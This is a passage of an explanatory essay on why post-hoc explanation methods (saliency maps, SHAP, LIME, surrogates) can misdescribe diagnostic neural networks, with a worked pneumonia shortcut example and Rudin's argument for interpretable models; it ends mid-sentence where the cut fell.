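# Limits of post-hoc explanations of diagnostic neural networks

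## How a diagnostic network produces an output and how it is explained afterwards

A diagnostic neural network is a computer model that takes a medical image or a patient's record and returns a number, which clinicians usually read as the likelihood of a disease. Developers collect past cases with known labels, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs agree well with those labels, so nobody writes its rules by hand. A model built this way can be accurate without giving reasons for its outputs, so developers and hospitals often run a second procedure on the finished model to explain them. The result is usually called a post-hoc explanation. Because it is calculated separately from the diagnosis, it can misdescribe how the model reached its output.

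### From scan to score to flag

A diagnostic network is a function that maps input features to an outcome. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) writes such a predictor as b: 𝒳ᵐ → 𝒴, where m is the number of features. The features are pixel brightness values for a scan, and entries such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results for a record. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An early example is the 121-layer chest X-ray network in *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017), which was trained on more than 100,000 images covering 14 diseases.

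Training searches for the weights w that make the error small. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, write the quantity to minimise as ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ρ(w), where ℓ measures how far the output for case i is from its label yᵢ and ρ constrains the weights. Neither term measures whether the output has a medical basis. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, such as a marker left by one hospital's scanner. Using a shortcut lowers the error just as well as using a real sign.

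The network outputs a score, and someone must set a threshold to turn that score into a flag. With a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, patients who score 0.51 and 0.99 are both flagged, while one who scores 0.49 is not. Most post-hoc methods explain the score, but counterfactual explanations usually address whether the patient was flagged.

### Why the weights do not give the reasons

A developer can print out every weight in a diagnostic network, but the printout would be enough to explain an output only if the model were very simple. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) begins with a linear model that gives an image I the score S(I) = wᵀI + b. Each pixel has one weight, and the size of that weight is the pixel's importance in every image. In a deep network, no pixel has a weight of this kind. A weight in a middle layer multiplies a quantity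 that depends on thousands of earlier weights and on the image, so its contribution changes from patient to patient.

Even a small neural network has more weights than a person can keep in mind. Wachter and colleagues trained a toy network to predict law students' grades from three inputs, and it had 941 weights. They put the deep networks of the time at more than ten million weights and human working memory at around seven items. They also quote a rule from MYCIN, an earlier medical program: if the organism is gram-negative and its shape is coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is Neisseria. A doctor can read that rule and disagree with it, but a trained network contains no such rule to read.

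### Methods that explain a single output

Post-hoc explanations can be global or local. A global explanation describes the logic of the whole model across all the patients it might be used on. A local explanation gives the reasons for one output, and the best-known methods are of this kind. Guidotti and colleagues treat the two as separate problems with separate solutions. A method that succeeds at one may not succeed at the other, because a feature that matters across the population may have no effect on a particular patient's score, and vice versa.

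The simplest post-hoc method uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when one pixel's brightness changes slightly and the rest stay the same. Simonyan and colleagues replace the network near an image I₀ with its best linear approximation, S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀. They then colour each pixel by the absolute size of its entry in w. This produces a heatmap, also known as a saliency map, and takes one backward pass through the network. A bright pixel is one where a small change would move the score a good deal. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it as a pixel the network is "looking at", which is a broader claim than the calculation supports.

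How much narrower is clear from a one-variable example in Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Take f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it does all its climbing before x reaches 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only input and accounts for the entire change. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline b, a reference input such as an all-black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from b to the actual input:

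attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

An attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. This method's attributions always sum to f(x) − f(b), and in the toy example x receives 1, as it should. However, every attribution is relative to the baseline. Black may reasonably represent the absence of content in a photograph, but in a chest X-ray it represents air, which is a diagnostic finding when it appears in the wrong place.

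Grad-CAM works further inside the network, on the small feature maps in an image network's later layers. Each map responds to some visual pattern and roughly records where it occurred. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient of the class score y with respect to each map Aₖ, average it over all positions to get one weight αₖ per map, and combine the maps as ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ). In the networks they used, the last layer's maps measured 14 by 14, so the whole image gets 196 cells, and the smooth colours that a reader sees come from stretching that grid over the picture. The final ReLU discards everything that counted against the class, so the map won't show a radiologist the evidence against pneumonia. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 100 studies, reports that methods of this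 general type dominate in the analysis of digitised tissue slides. It found that most methods were post-hoc, local and tied to a particular kind of network.

LIME needs no access to the network's interior. For an image, the procedure in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and records the network's score for each copy. It then fits a simple linear model g to those scores, giving more weight to copies that are more like the original. It chooses g to minimise L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L measures the mismatch between g and the network f in the neighbourhood πₓ of the case, and Ω penalises complexity. The patches with the largest weights in g are the explanation. In the paper's medical illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence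 for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that greying out patches cannot reveal that a model relies on the overall tint of a picture, and that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the network is highly non-linear even close to the case. Innani and colleagues add that in pathology, a slide with a blank square in it resembles no real tissue, and the network's reaction to it distorts the attribution.

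SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from a base value, the model's average output when no feature of the patient is known, and reveal the features one at a time, noting how far each moves the output. Because the movement depends on the order, they average over all orders. For M features this gives

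φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i. The base value and the φᵢ sum exactly to the patient's score. Exact calculation is slow, since the number of sets doubles with each added feature, and software works with estimates. It must also decide what "not known" means, usually by filling the gap with values from other patients, so SHAP too depends on a baseline.

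Two methods can produce attributions that add up exactly to a model's output but divide it differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁ because it is the smaller input all along the path. The game-theory rule splits the output equally, since neither input can raise it while the other is still at zero. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, and the researchers concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective".

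A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output, rather than how much credit each part of the input deserves. Wachter and colleagues search for an altered input x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where the first term pulls the output towards the target y′ and d keeps x′ close to the real patient's data x. They raise λ until the output is close enough to the target. They applied this to a network that scores women of Pima heritage for diabetes risk, looking for changes that would have given each woman a score of 0.5. For one woman, an insulin reading of 154.3 two hours into the test would have brought her score to 0.51. This result describes the network and does not show that changing her insulin would change her risk. The method has a further problem with images, because the nearest image that flips the output often differs from the original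 by specks too faint for a person to see and is unlike any image a camera would produce.

### Surrogate models of a whole network

The usual way to explain a network as a whole is to train a second, simpler model to imitate it on all inputs. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes an early example, a program named TREPAN. It runs as many invented cases through the network as it needs and builds a decision tree from the outputs, with at most 15 branching questions. On records of 303 heart patients, the tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of the test cases. It diagnosed 81.8% correctly, compared with 84.5% for the network and 74.6% for the better of two standard programs that built trees directly from the data.

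This kind of agreement, called fidelity, is a useful but incomplete measure. For roughly one heart patient in seventeen, the tree explained a diagnosis that the network had not given. Fidelity also compares only outputs, so two models can agree on a patient for different reasons. A surrogate with high fidelity can still miss what makes the network accurate. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate closely matched a network that predicted medical insurance costs, with a score of 0.92, but predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did.

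### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness, which readers easily confuse. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader, while faithfulness is how accurately it reports the input features and internal computations that produced the output and would change it if altered. A heatmap that highlights an inflamed lung is plausible to any radiologist, but the radiologist's approval is not evidence for or against its faithfulness, which depends only on the network. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and would not need an explanation.

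An explanation's usefulness is also a poor guide to how accurately it describes the system's reasoning. They imagine a text system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing true about how the system reached its answers. They worry most about a persuasive but inaccurate explanation given to someone who has to act on it. Their example is a judge, but a doctor choosing a treatment is in much the same position.

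### False reports and partial reports

An explanation can be unfaithful because it misrepresents the network, or because it is accurate but leaves most of the network out. Surrogate models are prone to misrepresenting the network, even for the case they explain. Lundberg and Lee show that with LIME's usual settings, the surrogate's output for that case can differ from the network's. A doctor might then be studying a linear model that gives the patient 0.6 when the network gave 0.8.

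A less obvious misreport occurs in dementia care. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, took 307 people with complete records, hid costly tests such as amyloid brain scans, and had models predict from the remaining data who would develop Alzheimer's disease. Between 12% and 23% of the total attribution went to the hidden tests, depending on how the system filled the gaps. When four tests were hidden, the share was 28% to 45%. The attribution may correctly describe the arithmetic, because the filler values were inputs and changing them could have changed the output. But a clinician would naturally take it to mean that a brain scan supported the prognosis, which is false.

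A gradient, by contrast, is exactly true of the network at the point where the software computes it. In the flattened toy function, the gradient at x = 2 is correctly zero, but it would be a mistake to conclude that x did not matter. Similarly, Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual which leaves a person's race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the output depended.

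The two faults need different checks. Comparing an explanation with the network's behaviour on altered inputs can expose a misreport. A partial report passes that comparison because everything in it is correct, so the remaining question is how much a reader can infer from it about other patients. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that for very complex models the answer may be nothing. Any explanation short enough to read is an approximation that loses some detail, so Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

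Researchers disagree about what to do with tools of this kind. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called in 2019 for an end to post-hoc methods and argues for interpretable models, whose computation a person can follow. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep approximate explanations and work out when one is faithful enough to be useful. Others would rather test the model than explain it. The European Society for Medical Oncology convened 37 experts who took a similar view. Innani and colleagues report that these experts considered performance and generalisability essential for AI-based biomarkers but only recommended explainability.

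## Explaining a model, explaining its decision and justifying the decision

A patient who asks a hospital to explain its pneumonia AI might want to know how the model works in general, why it flagged her X-ray, why her doctor acted on the flag, or whether she really has pneumonia. Post-hoc methods address only the first two questions. People can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another, and a small invented model shows how much the answers can differ.

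### A pneumonia model with two inputs

Suppose a model scores chest X-rays for pneumonia using two features. It adds 0.3 for an opacity, a pale patch in the lung that pneumonia can cause, and 0.6 for the text marker that a portable scanner prints on its images. It flags any patient who scores 0.5 or more. Staff take portable scanners to patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, so the model can use the marker as a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, warned that a real network could learn to score portable scans higher in this way.

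| What the X-ray contains | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity and marker | 0.9 | Yes |
| Marker only | 0.6 | Yes |
| Opacity only | 0.3 | No |
| Neither | 0 | No |

Suppose a man's X-ray shows both the opacity and the marker, and the model gives it a score of 0.9. Without the opacity, the score would be 0.6 and the model would still flag him, but without the marker, the score would be 0.3 and the model would not.

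The model adds two numbers, one for the marker and one for the opacity, and the marker counts for twice as much. At this threshold, the model flags every portable scan and nothing else. It flagged this man because his scan was portable. The opacity contributed a third of his score but made no difference to the flag.

An explanation of why the man's doctor acted on the model's flag has to describe her reasons. She may have acted because the hospital had told her that the model was accurate, she could see the opacity herself, and the man had a fever. She may have known nothing about the marker. Further tests will have to establish whether he has pneumonia, because no description of the model can.

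### The score and the flag

The first question calls for a global explanation and the second for a local one. Guidotti and colleagues call these the model explanation problem and the outcome explanation problem. Their survey has two more categories, which *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) restates for medicine. Model inspection means finding a particular property of a model, such as how much the score rises when a scanner marker appears, without describing the whole model. Transparent box design means building a readable model that performs as well as an opaque one. All four categories concern the model, not whether a doctor should act on its output or whether the patient is ill.

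An outcome explanation also has to specify which outcome it explains. SHAP, for instance, divides up the difference between a patient's score and the model's average score. In Zech and colleagues' data from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, about 80% of the X-rays with a scanner-type label were portable. Suppose the same were true of the invented model's patients, and that 30% of them had opacities. The average score would then be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.57. For a model that only adds, SHAP multiplies each feature's weight by the gap between the patient's value and the average:

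marker: 0.6 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.12

opacity: 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.21

The two add up to 0.33, the difference between 0.57 and 0.9. The opacity now ranks above the marker. The arithmetic is correct, because most patients have the marker and so the opacity does more to set this man's score apart. But the ranking will mislead the doctor if she wants to know why the model flagged him, since the model would still flag him without the opacity.

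The reason the man is flagged also depends on the threshold. If the hospital raises it to 0.7 without changing the network, he is flagged only when both features are present, and removing either one clears him.

### Reasons for acting on a flag

The doctor's question calls for a justification, not an explanation. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, define explanations as the actual reasons for a decision and justifications as good reasons for it. They complain that the two often differ in explainable AI, and give the example of programs that "explain" a prediction with no access to the model beyond that one prediction. Such a program can offer a good reason for the diagnosis but cannot find the actual one. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes much the same distinction.

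*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) credits XPLAIN, a program Swartout described in 1983, as one of the first systems to make this distinction. The review also warns that a justification can deceive. Telling users that the country's best physicians contributed to a system may persuade them to adopt it, but does not show them where it fails.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) use a distinction from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason is one that supports the act, whether or not it moved anyone. They argue that post-hoc methods are meant to provide motivating reasons but provide normative reasons at most. In the pneumonia case, the marker corresponds loosely to a motivating reason, since a model has no motives, and the opacity is a normative reason to treat the man. An explanation that mentioned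 only the opacity would give the doctor a good reason to treat him but would be wrong about why the model flagged him.

Babic and colleagues conclude that an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for using a model ethically. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain, because trials and regulators gave them grounds to trust it. To show that an explanation is not sufficient, Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent program that allocates donor organs fairly, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone can understand this rule and see why it should be rejected. The pneumonia model's whole rule also fits in a sentence, and no hospital that read it should use the model.

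The sports car example also counts a little against their conclusion, because it shows that an explanation can quickly reveal that a model is unjustified, even if it may not justify one. Reading the rule exposed the fault at once, whereas someone with only the program's results would have had to think of sorting patients by car.

The kind of justification needed also depends on who needs it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) treats justification as a matter of using the model on everyone it might affect, and distinguishes epistemic justification, which concerns reliability, from moral justification, which covers fairness and legitimacy. This account fits the hospital that buys the model better than the doctor, who has to treat a single patient. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) compares her position with that of a doctor who knows a drug's average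 effect in a trial but still has to work out what is best for one patient. Similarly, a model's overall accuracy may not show whether it is reliable in a particular case.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that a post-hoc explanation cannot justify a model's output, but they think it can help a clinician justify her own decision. For that she also needs what they call, following Theunissen and Browning, institutional explanations, which cover who built the system, what its developers did to avoid bias, and how they worked with clinicians. This seems right, but only if the post-hoc explanation is accurate. Laws may require only part of this. A Canadian bill of 2022, which Babic and colleagues cite, would have required the "reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction", and an explanation could meet that requirement in full without including the doctor's reasons for treating a patient.

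### A correct diagnosis on a bad basis

Suppose further tests confirm that the man has pneumonia. The flag was correct and the doctor was right to treat him, but the model still flagged him because of the scanner. If he had been well enough to walk to the radiology department, the same lungs would have scored 0.3 and the model would have missed him. A woman in the next bed with a broken hip and clear lungs would score 0.6 and be flagged.

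High accuracy can hide this. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 50 have pneumonia. Staff used the portable scanner for 45 of the patients with pneumonia and 5 of those without. A model that flags every portable scan is right about 90 patients. If the hospital then starts using portable scanners for everybody, the model flags all 100 patients and is right about only 50, although neither the model nor the disease has changed.

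A model can base its diagnosis on a real sign of disease and still be wrong. A model that responded only to opacities, for example, would also flag some patients whose opacity came from a tumour or from fluid. A doctor therefore needs separate evidence for the basis of an output and for its correctness.

### Reliability, faithfulness and the disease

It is tempting to think that two good checks could close the gap. If a model is reliable and an explanation describes it faithfully, surely the explanation describes the disease as well. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that it does not follow. They write f for the real phenomenon, h* for the trained model and g* for the explanation, and link them in a chain:

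f ← h* ← g*

Each arrow means "approximates". Reliability concerns the link between model and world, and researchers check it by comparing predictions with outcomes. Faithfulness concerns the link between explanation and model, and researchers check it against the model alone. Neither check covers the phenomenon's structure, by which Oh and Jin mean its causal or mechanistic organisation. Passing both checks, however high the scores, therefore cannot show that the model works as the disease does.

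The easiest of the three cases is a shortcut that fails on external data. One COVID-19 network relied partly on the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, which external validation exposed. Even in this case, a faithful heatmap shows the letters in the same colours as an infected lung, so the reader has to know something about X-rays to tell which one is spurious.

Suppose instead that sick patients lie one way for their X-rays and healthy patients another at every hospital that anyone can test. One model uses signs of the disease and a second uses only posture. They make identical predictions on every available patient, so their validation records are identical. Testing at another hospital does not help, because by assumption the pattern holds there too. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the models, but no such patient occurs naturally, so researchers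 would have to alter an image or find a ward that positions everyone alike. Either way, they need to know something about the disease or the hospital that neither check supplies. The problem with the pneumonia model is much easier to detect, since some people with pneumonia do walk to the radiology department.

Finally, Oh and Jin imagine a model that is right about every possible input and uses no shortcut. Two such models could reach the same answers through different internal steps, with only one of them matching the steps in nature. Both could have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who took her model's explanation for an account of the disease would be right only if she happened to have the matching model.

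One reply is to build known causes into the model, so that a faithful explanation has to include them. Oh and Jin agree that this can work, but point out that the knowledge then comes from the modeller. They also note that this knowledge covers only the steps the modeller specified, not how the model carries out each one.

The argument is convincing about what the two checks can prove, but it doesn't establish how often a reliable model fails to match its subject. The perfect model shows only that a mismatch is possible. To argue that mismatches are a practical concern, Oh and Jin rely on the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who holds that machine learning models commonly predict through correlations quite unlike the causes at work. Oh and Jin do accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis about the disease, provided that outside theory or experiment supports it.

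### A doctor reading a faithful heatmap

If the doctor has a well-validated network and a faithful heatmap that is bright over the man's lower right lung, she might conclude that he has pneumonia there. The validation supports the diagnosis of pneumonia, and the heatmap shows that the network used those pixels. Neither supports the claim about where the infection is, because the validation compared the network's flags with diagnoses and never compared bright regions with infected ones.

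She also does not know what the network detected in the bright region. In Grote's phrase, heatmaps "tell clinicians where to look but not what to see". Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that a single pixel means nothing by itself, so a highlight over a kidney does not establish that the model recognised a kidney. They think highlights in patient records are easier to interpret, since a glucose reading has a clear meaning.

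*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes how the error happens in skin cancer diagnosis. A dermatologist sees a highlight on the lower left of a mole, looks more closely and finds a suspicious feature there. She assumes that the model used it. But if the same area contains a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, the model could equally have responded to that.

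Oh and Jin were writing about scientists who want to learn how a phenomenon works, so their argument needs some adjusting before it applies to a doctor on a ward, who mostly wants to know whether her patient has pneumonia. They accept that a reliable model's prediction is a reason to believe what it predicts. The doctor can therefore treat the network's flag as evidence even if the network works nothing like the disease. Their perfect model would be useful to her, although it is a problem for the scientist.

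The doctor still has to make a smaller inference, from "the network used this region" to "the disease is in this region". Developers can test this inference directly by comparing the heatmaps' bright regions with sites of infection that radiologists confirm. Heatmaps that passed would have a record of locating disease reliably, which is different from being faithful to the network.

The clinic also provides much of the knowledge that Oh and Jin say has to come from elsewhere. The doctor can look at the lung, examine the man and order blood tests. Cinà and colleagues describe doctors routinely weighing conflicting results, such as a scan that suggests infection in a patient whose blood shows no sign of one, and they expect doctors to weigh explanations alongside these results. This works best if the doctor reads the X-ray before she sees the heatmap. If she uses the bright patch to decide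 where to look, her own finding is no longer fully independent of it.

A faithful explanation may be most useful to her as a reason to discount a flag. Suppose she learns that 0.6 of the man's 0.9 came from the scanner marker. She already knew that he was too ill to leave his bed and had taken that into account. The other 0.3 came from an opacity she can see herself, so the flag adds almost nothing to what she knew. This reasoning requires an accurate account of the model and some medical knowledge, but she doesn't have to assume that the model works as the disease does. Oh and Jin's argument doesn't count against using an explanation in this way.

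### From the rule to the patient and back

Someone who knows a network's general rule completely may still find a single output puzzling, so a good answer to one question about the model can be a poor answer to another. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that complexity never makes something unexplainable. On one standard account, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts, and a longer deduction is still a deduction. For a diagnostic network, the learned weights could serve as the laws and the patient's pixels as the facts, and the score would follow. Erasmus and colleagues say that complexity does damage understanding, because nobody who worked through millions of weights would then know why the patient scored 0.9.

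Shortening the rule makes it easier to read but can leave out what explains an individual patient's result. "Portable scans score higher on average" is true of the invented model, but it doesn't help explain why some other network gave a portable scan a low score. Freiesleben and König similarly criticise partial dependence plots, which chart how a model's average output changes with one feature, because they can be so general that they hide bad behaviour in particular cases.

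Inferring how the model works from one patient's explanation is no safer. The man's explanation, 0.3 for the opacity and 0.6 for the marker, happens to hold for everyone with those features because the invented model only adds. A second network could follow the same rule but subtract 0.5 whenever a pacemaker is visible. The man has no pacemaker, so both networks would give him 0.9, and a list of what raised his score would be the same for both. Suppose the next patient has an opacity, a portable scan and a pacemaker. The first network scores her 0.9 and flags her, while the second scores her 0.4 and does not. The man's explanation is true of both networks, so nobody could tell from it that they would treat her differently.

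Babic and colleagues give the example of two loan applicants, Steve and Stacey. The weights that LIME gives for Steve would generally be wrong for Stacey, because LIME uses a linear model, which can match a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere. Collecting many explanations helps to some extent. Grote suggests grouping the heatmaps of many patients, which ought to reveal a shortcut as common as the scanner marker but could easily miss one that affects only the few patients with pacemakers.

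## The case for interpretable models in place of explained black boxes

The two-input pneumonia model needs no second procedure to explain it, because its whole rule fits in a sentence. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), Rudin argues that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards. She bases this on a logical claim about what explanations can do and a factual claim that readable models give up little accuracy.

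### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of the behaviour of a black box. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes. If an explanation matched everything the original model computes, it would equal the original, and a hospital could use it and discard the black box. An explanation simpler than the original model must therefore be inaccurate for some patients.

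She also describes several practical problems. When something goes wrong, developers have two models to troubleshoot instead of one. A user who has information the model did not use cannot tell how far to adjust an opaque score. Complicated models also make clerical errors more likely. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 entries per person. If staff mistype 1% of entries at random, 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, of the forms contain at least one mistake.

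An interpretable model avoids the logical problem because its explanation is the calculation itself. For tabular data, it can be a short list of rules or a points score of the kind doctors already use. Rudin reports that three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. She suggests banning the use of black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Under either rule, the case against a particular black box depends on how its accuracy compares with that of an interpretable model.

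### Wrong, partial and misleading explanations

Rudin's argument is sound for surrogate models, which fit her definition of an explanation, but some post-hoc explanations are not models. "Without the scanner marker, this man would have scored 0.3" is exactly true of the invented pneumonia model, though it does not come close to reproducing that model. Rudin notes that a logical model can be large while each of its explanations is small. In a decision tree with thousands of branches, a patient's record passes through only a handful of questions, and listing them gives a short, accurate account of her result.

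The objection that explanations are wrong therefore doesn't apply to a true but partial report. Another of Rudin's objections still may, that an explanation can leave out so much that it makes no sense. She shows two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical. Someone who saw only the husky heatmap would think it supported the right answer. How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. One true sentence is enough to tell a hospital that a scanner marker changed a flag, and Rudin accepts that even an explained black box would have exposed the marker that Zech and colleagues found.

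An inexact explanation does not necessarily mislead. If a surrogate model gives a patient 0.91 when the network gives 0.90, the error is harmless. Hatherley and colleagues point out that doctors already rely on human experts whose stated reasons do not reproduce how they reached a judgement. But a surrogate can also match the outputs closely and still mislead. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlations with age and criminal history. If so, a surrogate that used race could copy the scores well while being wrong about how COMPAS produced them.

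Rudin's example of an untrustworthy surrogate matches the black box's output 90% of the time. Among 1,000 patients, it misdescribes 100, and a doctor reading one explanation cannot tell whether her patient is among them. Software could catch these cases by running both models on each patient and withholding the explanation when their outputs differ. But those 100 patients would then have no explanation, and the check would miss any case where the two models produce the same output for different reasons.

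The overall rate also doesn't show which patients the surrogate and the network disagree about. Suppose the network flags 50 of the 1,000 patients. A surrogate that flags nobody agrees with the network on 95% of patients, but it is wrong about all 50 whose flags a doctor might want explained. Developers should at least report the rate of agreement among flagged patients. No rate is safe in general, so they should decide how much error to tolerate by asking what a doctor would do with a wrong explanation.

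Interpretable models have a milder version of the same problem. *No silver bullet* argues that people cannot reliably find a correct and concise explanation just by inspecting such a model. The path through a decision tree may include many questions whose answers made no difference to the result. The article recommends calculating which answers were needed, which software can do efficiently for decision trees. An interpretable model can thus also benefit from a post-hoc step, but one that can guarantee a correct explanation.

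### Why an accurate interpretable model might exist

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. When the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age or a laboratory result, she finds that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well. In her work on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) takes a similar view and recommends designs such as neural additive models, in which each input contributes through a curve that a doctor can see plotted.

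Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models. Many different models can usually come close to the best possible accuracy on a finite dataset. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and argues that a large and varied set probably contains at least one simple model. She presents this as likely, not proven. The argument is harder to apply to scans, because even a very simple rule about pixel values would mean nothing to a radiologist. Developers must first decide what would make an image model readable, and then search for one.

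### Prototypes for breast masses

Barnett, Schwartz, Rudin and colleagues (2021) built *IAIA-BL*, an interpretable model for assessing masses on mammograms. Radiologists describe a mass partly by its margin. A circumscribed margin is sharply defined, an indistinct margin is blurred, and a spiculated margin has spikes, a possible sign of cancer. The model scores the mass for each type of margin by comparing it with stored examples, called prototypes, and then estimates the chance of cancer from those scores alone.

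The early layers of the network turn the image into a 14-by-14 grid with 512 numbers in each cell. The model has 11 prototypes, each of them a cell from a training image. It measures the squared distance d between each prototype and each cell of the new image, and converts it to a similarity:

s = log[(d + 1) / (d + ε)]

Here ε is a small constant, so s is large when the two nearly match and approaches zero as they diverge. For each prototype the model averages the nine highest similarities, and a weighted sum of these averages gives a score for each type of margin. The cancer score is then

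−16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

which a fixed formula turns into a probability. A radiologist can see the prototypes, the matching regions and the weights, and can reject a poor match.

Barnett and colleagues compared the interpretable model with VGG-16, an ordinary network with the same kind of early layers. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For margin type, the interpretable model scored 0.951 and VGG-16 scored 0.947. For cancer, the interpretable model scored 0.84 and VGG-16 scored 0.87, while radiologists who had more information scored 0.91. These results are encouraging but imprecise, because the test set had only 78 images. The 95% confidence interval for the interpretable model's cancer score runs from 0.74 to 0.94. The team also excluded two margin types, which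 accounted for 620 of the 1,136 masses in their data.

The interpretable design did not prevent shortcuts. The team first tried an existing prototype network, which had high validation accuracy but matched parts of the image unrelated to the margin. They then had a radiologist mark the relevant areas on 30 images and penalised prototypes that matched anywhere else. In the final model, 94% of the most strongly matching pixels lay within the lesion area, but only 41% lay on the parts of the margin the radiologist had marked.

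The corresponding figures for VGG-16 with Grad-CAM heatmaps were 45% and 21%, and Barnett and colleagues conclude that VGG-16 freely used irrelevant information. That conclusion depends on Grad-CAM being accurate, but they also say that its heatmaps may not match how the model makes decisions. Some of the stray highlights could therefore be errors in the heatmaps.

Prototypes also leave much unexplained. The distance d compares lists of 512 numbers that a person looking at two patches of breast tissue cannot see. The network might match the patches by texture while the radiologist assumes it matched the spikes. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of these methods in medical imaging, adds that each cell draws on a wide area of the image, so a match may depend on pixels outside the displayed patch. The survey therefore calls for separate tests of faithfulness, such as removing the matched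 region. Post-hoc heatmaps need the same kind of test. Prototypes do make some faults easier to repair. For example, if one represents a text marker, developers can set its weight to zero.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model uses named findings instead of stored examples. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) applied the design to 36,369 knee X-ray records. One part of the network estimates findings that a radiologist might report, such as bone spurs, and another part grades the arthritis from those estimates alone. A doctor who disagrees with a finding can correct it and see how the grade changes. The paper describes the models' accuracy as competitive with that of standard networks.

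The listed findings explain the output only if the concept scores carry no other information. Suppose a pneumonia model scores an opacity as 0.81 on a portable scan and 0.79 on any other scan. Both scores tell the doctor that there is an opacity, but f can work out the type of scanner from the second decimal place. Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines one form of it as

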